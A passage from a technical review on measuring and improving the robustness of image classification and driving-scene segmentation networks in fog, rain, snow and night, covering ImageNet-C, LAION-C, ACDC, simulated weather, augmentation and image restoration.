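Ben-David and colleagues' bound limits how large the error in new conditions can be, but measuring the actual error requires labeled test images from those conditions. Researchers can record real fog and snow and pay for the labeling, or they can run a program that damages clean test images, which costs almost nothing because the existing labels still apply. Damaged images also allow a cleaner comparison, because the scene is identical before and after, so only the damage can explain a drop in accuracy. However, the damage may not resemble anything a camera records outdoors.

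### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set that became the model for later corruption benchmarks. Programs apply 15 corruptions to every ImageNet validation image at five severities each, producing 75 damaged versions of the image. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression).

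The simulated weather is crude. For fog, the program lays a random cloud texture over each photograph, using a different texture each time. ImageNet photographs come without distances, so the program cannot fade far objects more than near ones, as Koschmieder's law requires.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich score each network against AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

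$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A network can have a much lower corruption error than AlexNet and still lose about as much accuracy when images are corrupted. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 80% of foggy images, averaged over the severities, and ResNet-50 misclassifies 60%. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 60/80, or 75%. On clean images, AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% and ResNet-50 23.9%, so fog raises their error rates by 36.5 and 36.1 points. The relative corruption error subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, which gives 99%. In their experiments, Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly found that ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but that relative robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and the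 ResNets.

The mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, however rarely they occur on a road, so a network can improve its score by handling pixelation better without improving in fog. The scores for individual corruptions are more informative. For ResNet-50, they ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur, with fog at 66%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions, since the benchmark should measure how well a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data. Later groups have built corruption benchmarks with the same design for lidar scans and 3D detection.

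### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

The relative corruption error was an early attempt to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a better method in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. In their example, one network's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second network is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 percentage points while the first loses 5.

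They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions, including several natural shifts, meaning test sets of unaltered photographs from other sources. One of these was ImageNetV2, a new test set that its makers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. Among networks with no special robustness training, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Effective robustness is the distance of a network above that trend:

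$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ gives the accuracy that an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy would have under the shift.

The trend is a straight line when both accuracies $a$ are on a logit scale, $\text{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the ends of the range, where each further point is harder to gain. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted the line to the average accuracy on five natural shifts, which include sketches, sculptures and household objects in odd positions:

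$$\text{logit}(\text{expected accuracy}) = 0.76 \cdot \text{logit}(\text{clean accuracy}) - 1.49$$

For a network with 76% clean accuracy, the logit is $\ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15$. Multiplying by the slope (also 0.76, by coincidence) and subtracting 1.49 gives −0.61, which converts back to an accuracy of $1/(1+e^{0.61})$, or about 35%. If the network reaches 60% under the shift, its effective robustness is 25 points.

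The next table applies the formula to accuracies that Crabbé and colleagues report for the ResNet-50 architecture after different kinds of training. CLIP, which learns from captions, can classify photographs without training on ImageNet's labels.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Expected under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
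| CLIP, on OpenAI's web data | 60% | 23% | 44% | 21 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76% | 35% | 43% | 8 |
| CLIP, on ImageNet photographs with captions | 28% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 16 points but barely changed accuracy under shift, a difference that would not be visible from the shifted scores alone. The last row suggests that CLIP's robustness comes from its varied web data, not from training with captions.

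Effective robustness has two weaknesses. The first is that it can rise even as a network's accuracy under the shift falls. On a test of nearly identical video frames, networks trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy under the shift was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable ResNet-50s without such training. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how much a method changes accuracy under the shift. The second, more fundamental weakness is that the score depends on which data count as clean. Crabbé and colleagues cite an analysis by Shi and others that used web photographs as a second reference alongside ImageNet and found that no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the rest. CLIP may therefore have looked robust partly because it was not trained on ImageNet.

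### Do artificial corruptions predict natural shifts?

Taori and colleagues used this score to test whether networks that resist artificial corruptions also resist natural shifts. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many methods did well on corruptions but gained nothing on ImageNetV2's new photographs. No single corruption predicted robustness to all the natural shifts. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most, but training on them did not make networks more robust to new datasets.

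Training on more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help reliably. One network trained on about 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while another trained on 300 million Google images lost 0.2 points.

The study shows that an average over many corruptions is not a general measure of robustness. It does not establish whether simulated fog predicts performance in real fog, because ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs and none of the study's other natural shifts tested weather. A corruption benchmark might predict performance in real weather better than performance on a new dataset. The study also contains an exception, in which training with a mixture of artificial image changes gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

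### Distortions that web-trained networks have not seen

A corruption benchmark tests how a network handles unfamiliar images only if the network hasn't seen similar corruptions in training. The corruptions in ImageNet-C were unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that they are no longer unfamiliar to networks trained on web collections such as LAION, which contain many blurred, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. When they searched LAION-400M for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions, they easily found images resembling those in the benchmark. A high score on ImageNet-C can now mean either that a network generalizes well or that it trained on similar corruptions. Even networks trained only on ImageNet can get indirect help, because some popular ways of altering training images improve ImageNet-C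 scores mainly by resembling its corruptions.

Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another photograph of similar color.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image and its color channels sideways and adds horizontal lines.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
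- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

Each has five strengths, from nearly harmless to so severe that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. The group applied them to 273 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, producing 131,040 test images.

To check that the new images are less familiar than ImageNet-C, the researchers used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two image collections by the average and spread of the features a network computes from them. Identical collections have an FID of zero. The FID from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new images. The researchers also fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 distorted training images to test whether the distortions leave enough information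 to recognize the object. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. Most of the original failures were therefore due to unfamiliar appearance rather than lost information. Retraining on ACDC was a way to separate the same two causes for bad weather.

The main experiment compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in a darkened laboratory. Each participant saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a cash bonus for accuracy. The best models were about as accurate as the best people on the Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines distortions, although people still beat every model on the most severe Vertical Lines. Older networks such as the ResNets were much less accurate than people on these three distortions. The best model was far more accurate than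 the best person on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard.

The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the best of 58 models has more chances of a high score than the best of 19 people, and people had a time limit. These advantages are unlikely to explain the wide gaps on three of the distortions. A few years earlier, people outperformed every network on tests of this kind, so the result is a real change. However, the models do not see images the way people do. Li and colleagues measured how much models and people erred on the same images, on a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (identical mistakes), and found values between 0 and 0.4. They suspect that the models also use the background.

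One objection is that drivers don't encounter distortions like the mosaic, and none of the six distortions grows stronger with distance, as fog does. Also, if a network handles fog well because its training data included plenty of fog, passengers benefit whether or not a researcher would call it generalization.

Li and colleagues accept the artificiality because web-trained models have probably already seen every realistic corruption, so a test of unforeseen conditions has to use unrealistic ones. Such a test is also useful for driving, because a vehicle will eventually encounter something that no dataset contains. Stickers hides parts of an object much as mud or wet snow on a lens does, and Luminance Checkerboard resembles abrupt changes between light and shadow. However, the weak correlations that Taori and colleagues found are a reason not to rely on these resemblances. LAION-C can help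 in choosing a backbone for conditions that nobody can specify, but measuring a network's performance in snow requires testing it in snow.

### ACDC

ACDC is the main benchmark of real images for measuring this loss. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded it with a GoPro camera over several days in Switzerland, mostly in towns but also on highways and in the countryside. Each recording contains only one condition, so the foggy drives took place by day and without rain. The group kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. ACDC scores therefore measure accuracy when conditions are close to their worst, not in an average winter, and they do not cover combinations such as rain at night.

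For every bad-weather drive in ACDC, the group drove the same route again on a clear day. A program aligned the two full GPS tracks and matched each bad-weather image with a clear-day image from roughly the same spot. Aligning full tracks handles routes that loop back on themselves better than picking the nearest point would. The pairs don't match exactly, because the traffic has changed and the camera is never in quite the same place. Selected images are at least 20 seconds or 50 meters apart. Each condition has 400 images for training, about 100 for validation and 500 for testing, and no place appears in more than one of these sets. The group withholds the test labels and scores submissions on a server, so a network trained on web data could have been trained on the test images but not on their labels.

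*LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) lists published test scores alongside those of its own compact network. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports results for REIN, which fine-tunes a large pretrained vision model, but these results are for the validation images. All figures are mIoU.

| Network | Labeled training images | Tested on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
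|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | Test set | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | Test set | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| HRNet | ACDC | Test set | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| LiDSeg | Simulated fog, then ACDC | Test set | 74.0 | 64.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-Adapter | ACDC | Test set | – | – | – | – | 78.4 |
| REIN | Cityscapes, ACDC's clear images | Validation set | 83.5 | 57.8 | 78.7 | 77.0 | – |
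| REIN | Cityscapes, all of ACDC | Validation set | 85.5 | 62.1 | 82.4 | 82.5 | – |

Among the test results in this comparison that are broken down by condition, the best scores are 74.7 in fog, 65.3 at night, 78.6 in rain and 77.2 in snow. ViT-Adapter has the best overall score, but its result is not broken down by condition. Labels for bad-weather images may also matter less than they used to. *ICM* (2026) reports a method that adapts from Cityscapes using unlabeled ACDC images and the DINOv3 backbone, and that beats earlier methods of this type by more than 1.9 points.

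The REIN rows can't be ranked with the others because they were scored on a different set of images, and the two sets differ in difficulty. LiDSeg scored 78.6 on the rainy test images but only 70.1 on the rainy validation images. It is more useful to compare the REIN rows with each other. Adding labeled bad-weather images raised their scores by 2.1 points in fog, 3.7 in rain, 4.3 at night and 5.6 in snow. For DeepLabv3+ in 2021, the difference between training on clear and bad-weather images was 23 to 36 points. This comparison is rough because REIN's clear images came from ACDC's own roads and camera, but a modern backbone trained mostly on good-weather images evidently loses much less accuracy than older networks did.

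REIN's results also show why one cannot measure the effect of fog simply by subtracting a foggy score from a clear one. Trained only on clear images, it scored 83.5 on the foggy validation images and 78.6 on the clear ones. Fog does not improve accuracy, so the foggy images, which show different scenes, must have shown easier ones. A drop in score between conditions means little unless the scenes match, as they do when clear images are artificially damaged.

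The server computes the overall score by pooling the pixels of all the images before calculating each class's IoU, so it is not the average of the scores for the four conditions. HRNet's four scores average 73.5, but its pooled score is 75.0. A class that is rare in one condition can lower that condition's mIoU while barely affecting the pooled score. For example, a DeepLabv3+ model trained and tested only on night images scored 8.3 for trucks.

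Night is the hardest condition for almost every network. According to Leta and colleagues, fog, rain and snow degrade images fairly uniformly, while night combines noise, low light and uneven lamplight. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ on each condition and tested it on the others. The network trained at night did better in fog (58.5) than the one trained on fog did at night (40.7).

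Each condition affects different classes, in ways that make physical sense. Snow gave the lowest scores for road and sidewalk, which look alike when covered in snow. Fog gave the lowest scores for people, riders and bicycles, probably because many of them are small and far away. People scored 53.5 in fog, compared with 78.2 in snow. Night lowered the scores for dark, unlit parts of the scene, such as buildings, vegetation and sky.

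High accuracy on clear images did not reliably predict accuracy in adverse conditions. HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes and was the best of four networks when trained on ACDC. Trained on Cityscapes alone, it scored 35.3 on ACDC, below the older DeepLabv2 at 38.0. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that HRNet had overfitted to Cityscapes. The linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy in ImageNet classifiers does not hold for street scenes in bad weather. ACDC also marks regions that people could not identify from the image alone, so a network can get credit for low confidence there.

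### Simulated and edited weather

ACDC has 500 test images per condition, from one country and one camera. Researchers would like to test more cameras, places and objects by turning existing labeled photographs into bad-weather ones, but the results must be realistic enough.

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. A language model changes the photograph's description, for instance by adding snow, and the diffusion model redraws the picture to match while keeping the original outlines, so the old labels still fit. The group edited Cityscapes photographs into four conditions and compared the results with older synthetic sets, using ACDC as the standard of realism. The figures are FID values, so lower is better.

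| Source of the images | Snow | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by diffusion model (2026) | 151 | 143 | 137 | 187 |
| GenVal, drawn by diffusion model from labels and text | 165 | 172 | 155 | 182 |
| Multi-weather, older style transfer | 197 | 190 | – | 154 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, physical fog formula | – | – | 164 | – |
| SHIFT, driving simulator | – | 242 | 273 | 274 |

Edited photographs came closest in snow, rain and fog, and the fully simulated streets were furthest off. The older style transfer came closest at night, and Yin, Li and colleagues suspect that diffusion models handle brightness and light poorly. A second measure was how often CLIP matched an image better to the description with the new weather than to the original description. It did so for all of the edited snow images but only 16% of the Multi-weather snow images. GenVal sometimes rearranges the street,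 so the labels no longer fit.

These distances are only a rough guide to realism. All of them are large, and part of each must come from the difference between the German streets in Cityscapes and the Swiss ones in ACDC. The paper is also unclear about which images the distances are measured against. In the text, the reference is ACDC's clear images, but in the table, ACDC's bad-weather images have a distance of zero. If the clear images were the reference, an image with too little fog would score well.

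The group then edited everyday photographs from two general datasets, Pascal VOC and COCO, and tested 13 segmentation models. Redrawing a photograph without changing anything lowered mIoU by only 1.2 and 0.7 points on average, so the drawing process itself does little harm. The edits had the following effects, measured against those redrawn images.

| Edit | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Color of the object | −2.7 | −2.0 |
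| Weather | −3.6 | −6.4 |
| Style, such as painting or sketch | −7.0 | −8.3 |
| Material of the object, such as wood or metal | −23.2 | −4.7 |

Yin, Li and colleagues conclude that changes of material reduce accuracy most. Their averages support this for Pascal VOC but not for COCO, where weather and style reduced accuracy more.

A loss of 4 to 6 points in bad weather is much smaller than the losses on ACDC, probably partly because of how the group built the test. They edited only photographs whose main object fills more than a fifth of the frame, while fog and darkness reduce accuracy mostly on small, distant objects. They also dropped pixels on which a trained segmentation model's loss was more than twice, or less than half, its usual value for that class. This removes bad edits, but also some pixels where the edit was correct and the network failed.

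Simulated fog can also understate how much accuracy is lost. A small version of LiDSeg, trained on Foggy Cityscapes, scored 74.2 in the densest simulated fog, only 2.5 points below its clear-weather score. Without further training, it scored 53.5 and 50.4 on two sets of real foggy photographs. Differences in cameras and streets explain part of this gap, but the simulated-fog score is still a poor estimate of either real-fog score.

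Images with edited weather may still be good enough to show which of two training methods is better. Yin, Li and colleagues tested three standard ways of altering training images, using their edited Pascal photographs as the test set. They also tested the three methods on ACDC, with other networks. Training with artificial blur, fog and noise raised scores on both test sets. Blanking out patches, or replacing them with patches from another photograph, lowered scores on both, though blanking lowered the score on the edited images by only 0.1 points.

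## Training on altered and simulated images, or restoring the image first

Researchers can use artificial fog and blur to train networks as well as test them. A network trained on altered copies of its images, which is called augmentation, may depend less on how clean photographs look. Simulation goes further by computing how a particular street would look in fog, or by using a generative model to redraw it in snow. Restoration instead cleans up the bad-weather image before the network receives it.

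### Mixing and restyling training images

A network that trains on one fixed distortion tends to memorize that distortion. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore used random mixtures of simple changes. For each training image, their program does the following:

1. It picks one to three operations at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of brightness levels, and applies them one after another.
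2. It does this twice more, starting from the original each time, which gives three altered versions.
3. It averages the three versions pixel by pixel, with random weights.
4. It blends the result with the original image, again with a random weight.

A long chain of image operations can make an object unrecognizable. Mixing short chains with the original image varies the training images while keeping the object visible. The method excludes brightness and contrast changes, noise and blur because ImageNet-C tests those.

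AugMix also has a consistency loss. The program makes two mixtures of each image, and the network predicts class probabilities $p$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the mixtures. With $M$ as the average of the three predictions, the training loss is

$$\ell(p, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\text{KL}(p\,\|\,M) + \text{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M) + \text{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\Big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a network that only distinguishes trucks from cars gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 for the original and the first mixture, but 0.3 for the second. The average is 0.7, and the penalty is 0.19 before weighting. If all three predictions were 0.9, the penalty would be zero.

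On CIFAR-10-C, the random chains alone lowered the error of one network from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%, and the error on clean images also fell slightly.

Geirhos and colleagues made their restyled training images with a method called adaptive instance normalization. A pretrained network turns a photograph and a painting into features $c$ and $s$, which consist of many channels. The method then gives each channel of the photograph the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same channel in the painting:

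$$\text{AdaIN}(c, s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c - \mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

A second network turns the result back into an image. The photograph still determines where each channel is strong or weak, so the image keeps the photograph's outlines but takes on the painting's colors and brushwork.

Training only on restyled images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both restyled and ordinary images gave 74.6% accuracy and reduced the mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%. Error fell for 13 of the 15 corruptions, all except brightness and zoom blur. In a separate test by Hendrycks and colleagues, restyling reduced the corruption error from 79% to 69% for Gaussian noise but raised it from 80% to 82% for zoom blur.

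### Why a gain on one corruption may not carry over

Training images can resemble a test corruption even when that corruption is excluded from training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks without motion blur and tested them on it. Color changes in training did not help, but shifts and other geometric changes helped a lot. Several overlaid, shifted copies of an image look much like motion blur.

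To measure such resemblance, they described each image change by how much it moves a network's features, averaged over a sample of images. They then drew 100,000 random changes from an augmentation method and defined its distance from a corruption as the distance between the corruption's average and the closest of those changes. Across 512 combinations of simple operations, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and brightness among the exceptions.

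The training sample closest to a corruption matters more than the average sample because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues mixed motion blur and impulse noise in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Training on a varied mixture can therefore help with many corruptions at once, but it helps little with a corruption that resembles nothing in the mixture.

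Mintun and colleagues also built a second set of corruptions, chosen to look unlike the standard ones. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) used both sets to test networks trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The figures are accuracies.

| Training | Clean images | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
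|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.0% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| AugMix | 62.4% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| With images from a diffusion model | 73.4% | 33.4% | 39.9% |
| Generated images, restyling and random simple changes | 73.1% | 49.3% | 44.7% |

AugMix added 11.5 points on the standard corruptions but only 3 on the dissimilar ones. Training on generated images added almost 9 points on both, but clean accuracy rose by even more, so the network had mostly improved in general. The diffusion model had also been trained on the larger ImageNet, which gave the network indirect access to extra data. The full combination performed best on both sets but took two to three times as long to train.

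### Adding fog to labeled photographs

If resemblance to the test condition matters this much, a network that must work in fog should train on images that resemble fog. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* introduces *Foggy Cityscapes*, a dataset made by applying the fog formula to labeled clear-weather photographs from Cityscapes. The formula requires a distance for every pixel, but the distances Cityscapes provides, which are computed from a pair of cameras, contain errors and large holes.

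The program first discards distances that would match points of different color in the two camera images. It divides the photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar color and fits a flat surface to the remaining distances in each patch. If a patch has too few valid distances, the program uses the surface from a nearby patch of similar color. From the completed distances it computes the transmission, smooths it without blurring across the edges of objects, and blends each pixel with the estimated atmospheric light. The objects stay in place, so the original labels still apply, though in very thick fog a label may mark a distant truck that is indistinguishable from the fog.

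Fog rarely comes with hard shadows, so the group kept only overcast scenes, 550 of the 3,475 finely labeled images. They fine-tuned a network on 498 of these and tested it on 101 real foggy photographs from Zurich and the web. The mIoU rose from 34.9 to 37.8. Filling in each missing distance with the nearest valid one, instead of fitting surfaces, gave only 36.2.

Fog simulation can also use unlabeled photographs. The group had a network label 20,000 clear photographs, then used its predictions as labels for the foggy versions. With a stronger network, RefineNet, mIoU on the real photographs was 44.3 without simulated fog, 46.3 after training on the 498 labeled images and 49.7 with the 20,000 added. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) used 25,000 entirely computer-generated foggy street scenes. Networks trained on these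 scenes did better on real fog than earlier methods, and adding the earlier data improved results further.

### Generated weather and rare scenes

The fog formula cannot make a road wet or cover it with snow. Diffusion models can, but they may also move, remove or add objects, which makes the labels wrong. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, from the engineering company Bosch, describes a way to limit these errors. The group recorded drives in the simulator CARLA and replayed them in fog, in rain and at night with every car and pedestrian in the same place. A diffusion model then redrew the scenes to look more realistic and to add snow, which CARLA lacks. The model drew some classes badly, such as cyclists, so the simulator's version of those objects was blended back in. The group then trained an image-translation network on matched pairs of clear and adverse images to change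 the weather, and applied it to ACDC's real, labeled clear-weather photographs.

The group trained REIN, the large pretrained network from the ACDC comparison above, on the clear photographs plus various additions. All figures are mIoU on ACDC's validation images.

| Added to the clear photographs | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
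| Simple augmentation | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Simple augmentation and generated weather | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real labeled bad-weather photographs | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

Training on generated weather images raised the overall score by 1.4 points, but simple augmentation (color changes, blurring and overlays) accounts for more than half of that gain, and the rest comes from higher scores on clear images. Averaged over the four bad conditions, simple augmentation scored 75.3 and the full method 75.2, compared with 78.1 for training on real labeled photographs. For a strong pretrained network, these generated images gave no measurable benefit over simple augmentation in bad weather.

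Generated data may help more than color changes with rare scenes, because changing colors cannot add an object, such as a horse on the road. A driving world model is a video generator trained on recorded drives. It can produce new drives from a description or a layout of the scene. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows generated videos of tigers and horses on the road and of heavy rain, snow and fog. A layout that specifies each vehicle's position can also serve as the label, provided the generator follows it. *Cosmos 3* (2026), from NVIDIA, includes a dataset that avoids this uncertainty by using a conventional simulator, which has an exact position for every object. A language model turns a written request into a simulated scene, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing in poor visibility, and the simulator renders many variations of it.

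Training a world model still requires real examples of bad weather. *AutoAWG* (2026) trains a generator of bad-weather driving videos partly on ACDC, turning the dataset's still photographs into short videos by zooming gradually toward the vanishing point. If a generator has trained on ACDC's test images, ACDC is no longer an independent test for networks trained on the generator's videos.

Realism scores poorly predict how useful generated images are for training. Siedel and colleagues got their best CIFAR-100 results after restyling 40 to 50% of the generated images, even though this raised the FID (higher is less realistic) from 3.3 to between 9.6 and 13.1. It is better to train a network on the images and test it on real ones. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradual image changes, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on half real and half generated images did better on a shifted set of real photographs,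 with little loss on ImageNet. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) reports that videos from NVIDIA's world model improved 3D lane and object detection, especially in difficult scenes, and still helped when added to a large real dataset.

A comparison of training with and without generated data is fair only if both runs are equally long. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) points out that earlier studies often trained first on generated data and then on real data, which took twice as long in total as the baseline's training on real data alone. When the baseline also trained for twice as long, the benefit of the generated data almost vanished. The paper's own method, which edits driving videos, improved detection and tracking at equal training lengths, with generated samples making up less than 2% of the data.

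### Restoring the image before recognition

Restoring the image first seems the most direct remedy because it leaves the recognition network unchanged, but removing fog is harder than adding it. A restoration program has to estimate distance and fog density from the foggy image itself, and its mistakes leave halos and false edges that were absent from the recognition network's training images. Where fog has destroyed information, the program can only fill in plausible detail.

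Restoration networks usually learn to minimize the average difference from a clear image, and researchers often score them by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error MSE, it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

Restoration can erase an important object while barely changing how good the image looks or its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), for which higher is better. Suppose a restored two-megapixel image is wrong by 0.02 at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a PSNR of 34.0 dB. If the restoration also erases a distant pedestrian, making 500 pixels wrong by about 0.3, the PSNR falls only to 33.7 dB.

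The *Foggy Cityscapes* paper tested three dehazing methods on real foggy photographs. With a network trained on clear images, one method made almost no difference and the other two lowered mIoU from 34.9 to below 30. Networks trained on simulated fog that was dehazed the same way scored 36.6 to 37.4, below the 37.8 reached without dehazing. One method gained half a point when the simulated fog was lighter. People who compared the pictures for safe driving also did not reliably prefer the dehazed ones.

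Newer restoration methods are better, but higher image quality still doesn't always mean more accurate recognition or detection. *Restore What Matters* (2026) shows a face, photographed through turbulent air, that looked better after restoration but matched the right person less well. In *RainDancer* (2026), the rain-removal method with the best image scores came second for object detection, though it still brought detection close to the level on clean video.

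Restoring the image first helps a detector trained only on clean images. *PhysDNet* (2026) reports recovering 55% of the accuracy that a standard detector lost in simulated fog with 50 m visibility, compared with 43% for the best competing method. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) reports recovering about three quarters of the lost accuracy on aerial images with several kinds of artificial damage. It also reports an improvement on real degraded images.

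Restoring images first is most useful when the detector can't be retrained, because much of the advantage disappears once the detector can train on degraded images. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that dehazing helped drone detectors trained on clean images, but training on foggy images helped more, and detectors trained that way showed little difference in performance between foggy and dehazed inputs. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review, found that the choice of dehazing method mattered much less after the detector had trained on dehazed images.

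### LiDSeg: restoration as a training signal

Leta and colleagues use restoration during training and then discard it. Their method, LiDSeg, adds a small second branch to an existing fast segmentation network. Both branches receive the foggy image. During training on *Foggy Cityscapes*, a decoder tries to rebuild the clear photograph from the second branch's features, which pushes those features to describe the scene behind the fog. In use there is no decoder, and the features $g$ of the second branch join the features $f$ of the segmentation network through a gate:

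$$f' = f + \lambda\, a \odot g$$

The network computes $a$, one number between 0 and 1 for each channel, from averages over the whole image. The operation $\odot$ multiplies each channel of $g$ by its number in $a$, and $\lambda$ is a learned overall strength. The group then fine-tunes the network on ACDC's labels, without any restoration.

The largest version of LiDSeg matched HRNet's score of about 75 mIoU on the ACDC test set with fewer parameters (39.5 million versus 65.9 million) and fewer operations per image (about 286 billion versus 696 billion). However, LiDSeg had extra training on simulated fog, and HRNet's score dates from 2021. Mask2Former, with 107 million parameters, reached 77.3 mIoU.

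The second branch adds only 2 to 3 million parameters, but its effect on speed varies. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, it slowed one network from 94 to 83 images per second and another from 350 to 205. Restoring the image first is slower. In dense simulated fog, LiDSeg reached 74.2 mIoU at 83 images per second. With the same small segmentation network, two restoration methods reached 71.5 mIoU at 54 images per second and 72.3 mIoU at 18 images per second.

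To isolate the effect of restoration, Leta and colleagues removed parts of the small version and measured mIoU on ACDC's validation images. The plain network scored 56.0, the network with the second branch and gate scored 67.0, and the full method scored 73.6. The second branch and gate thus added 11.0 points, and learning to restore added another 6.6. The gain in simulated fog may be overstated because the baseline is surprisingly weak. A widened plain network trained on the same foggy images scored only 56.9 in dense fog, 13.5 points below its clear-weather score, whereas networks trained on fog in the original *Foggy Cityscapes* experiments stayed fairly stable up to the density they had trained on.

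Like most networks tested on ACDC, LiDSeg is weakest at night. Leta and colleagues found that fog, rain and snow change an image's channels in similar ways, with correlations above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for night. A gate that raises or lowers a channel across the whole image suits fog better than a night street with both lamplight and deep shadow. Another likely reason is that the restoration training used only foggy images, and dark photographs often contain too little detail to rebuild. Training on all four conditions together still raised night scores by up to 12 points over training on night images alone.

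## Starting from large pretrained vision models

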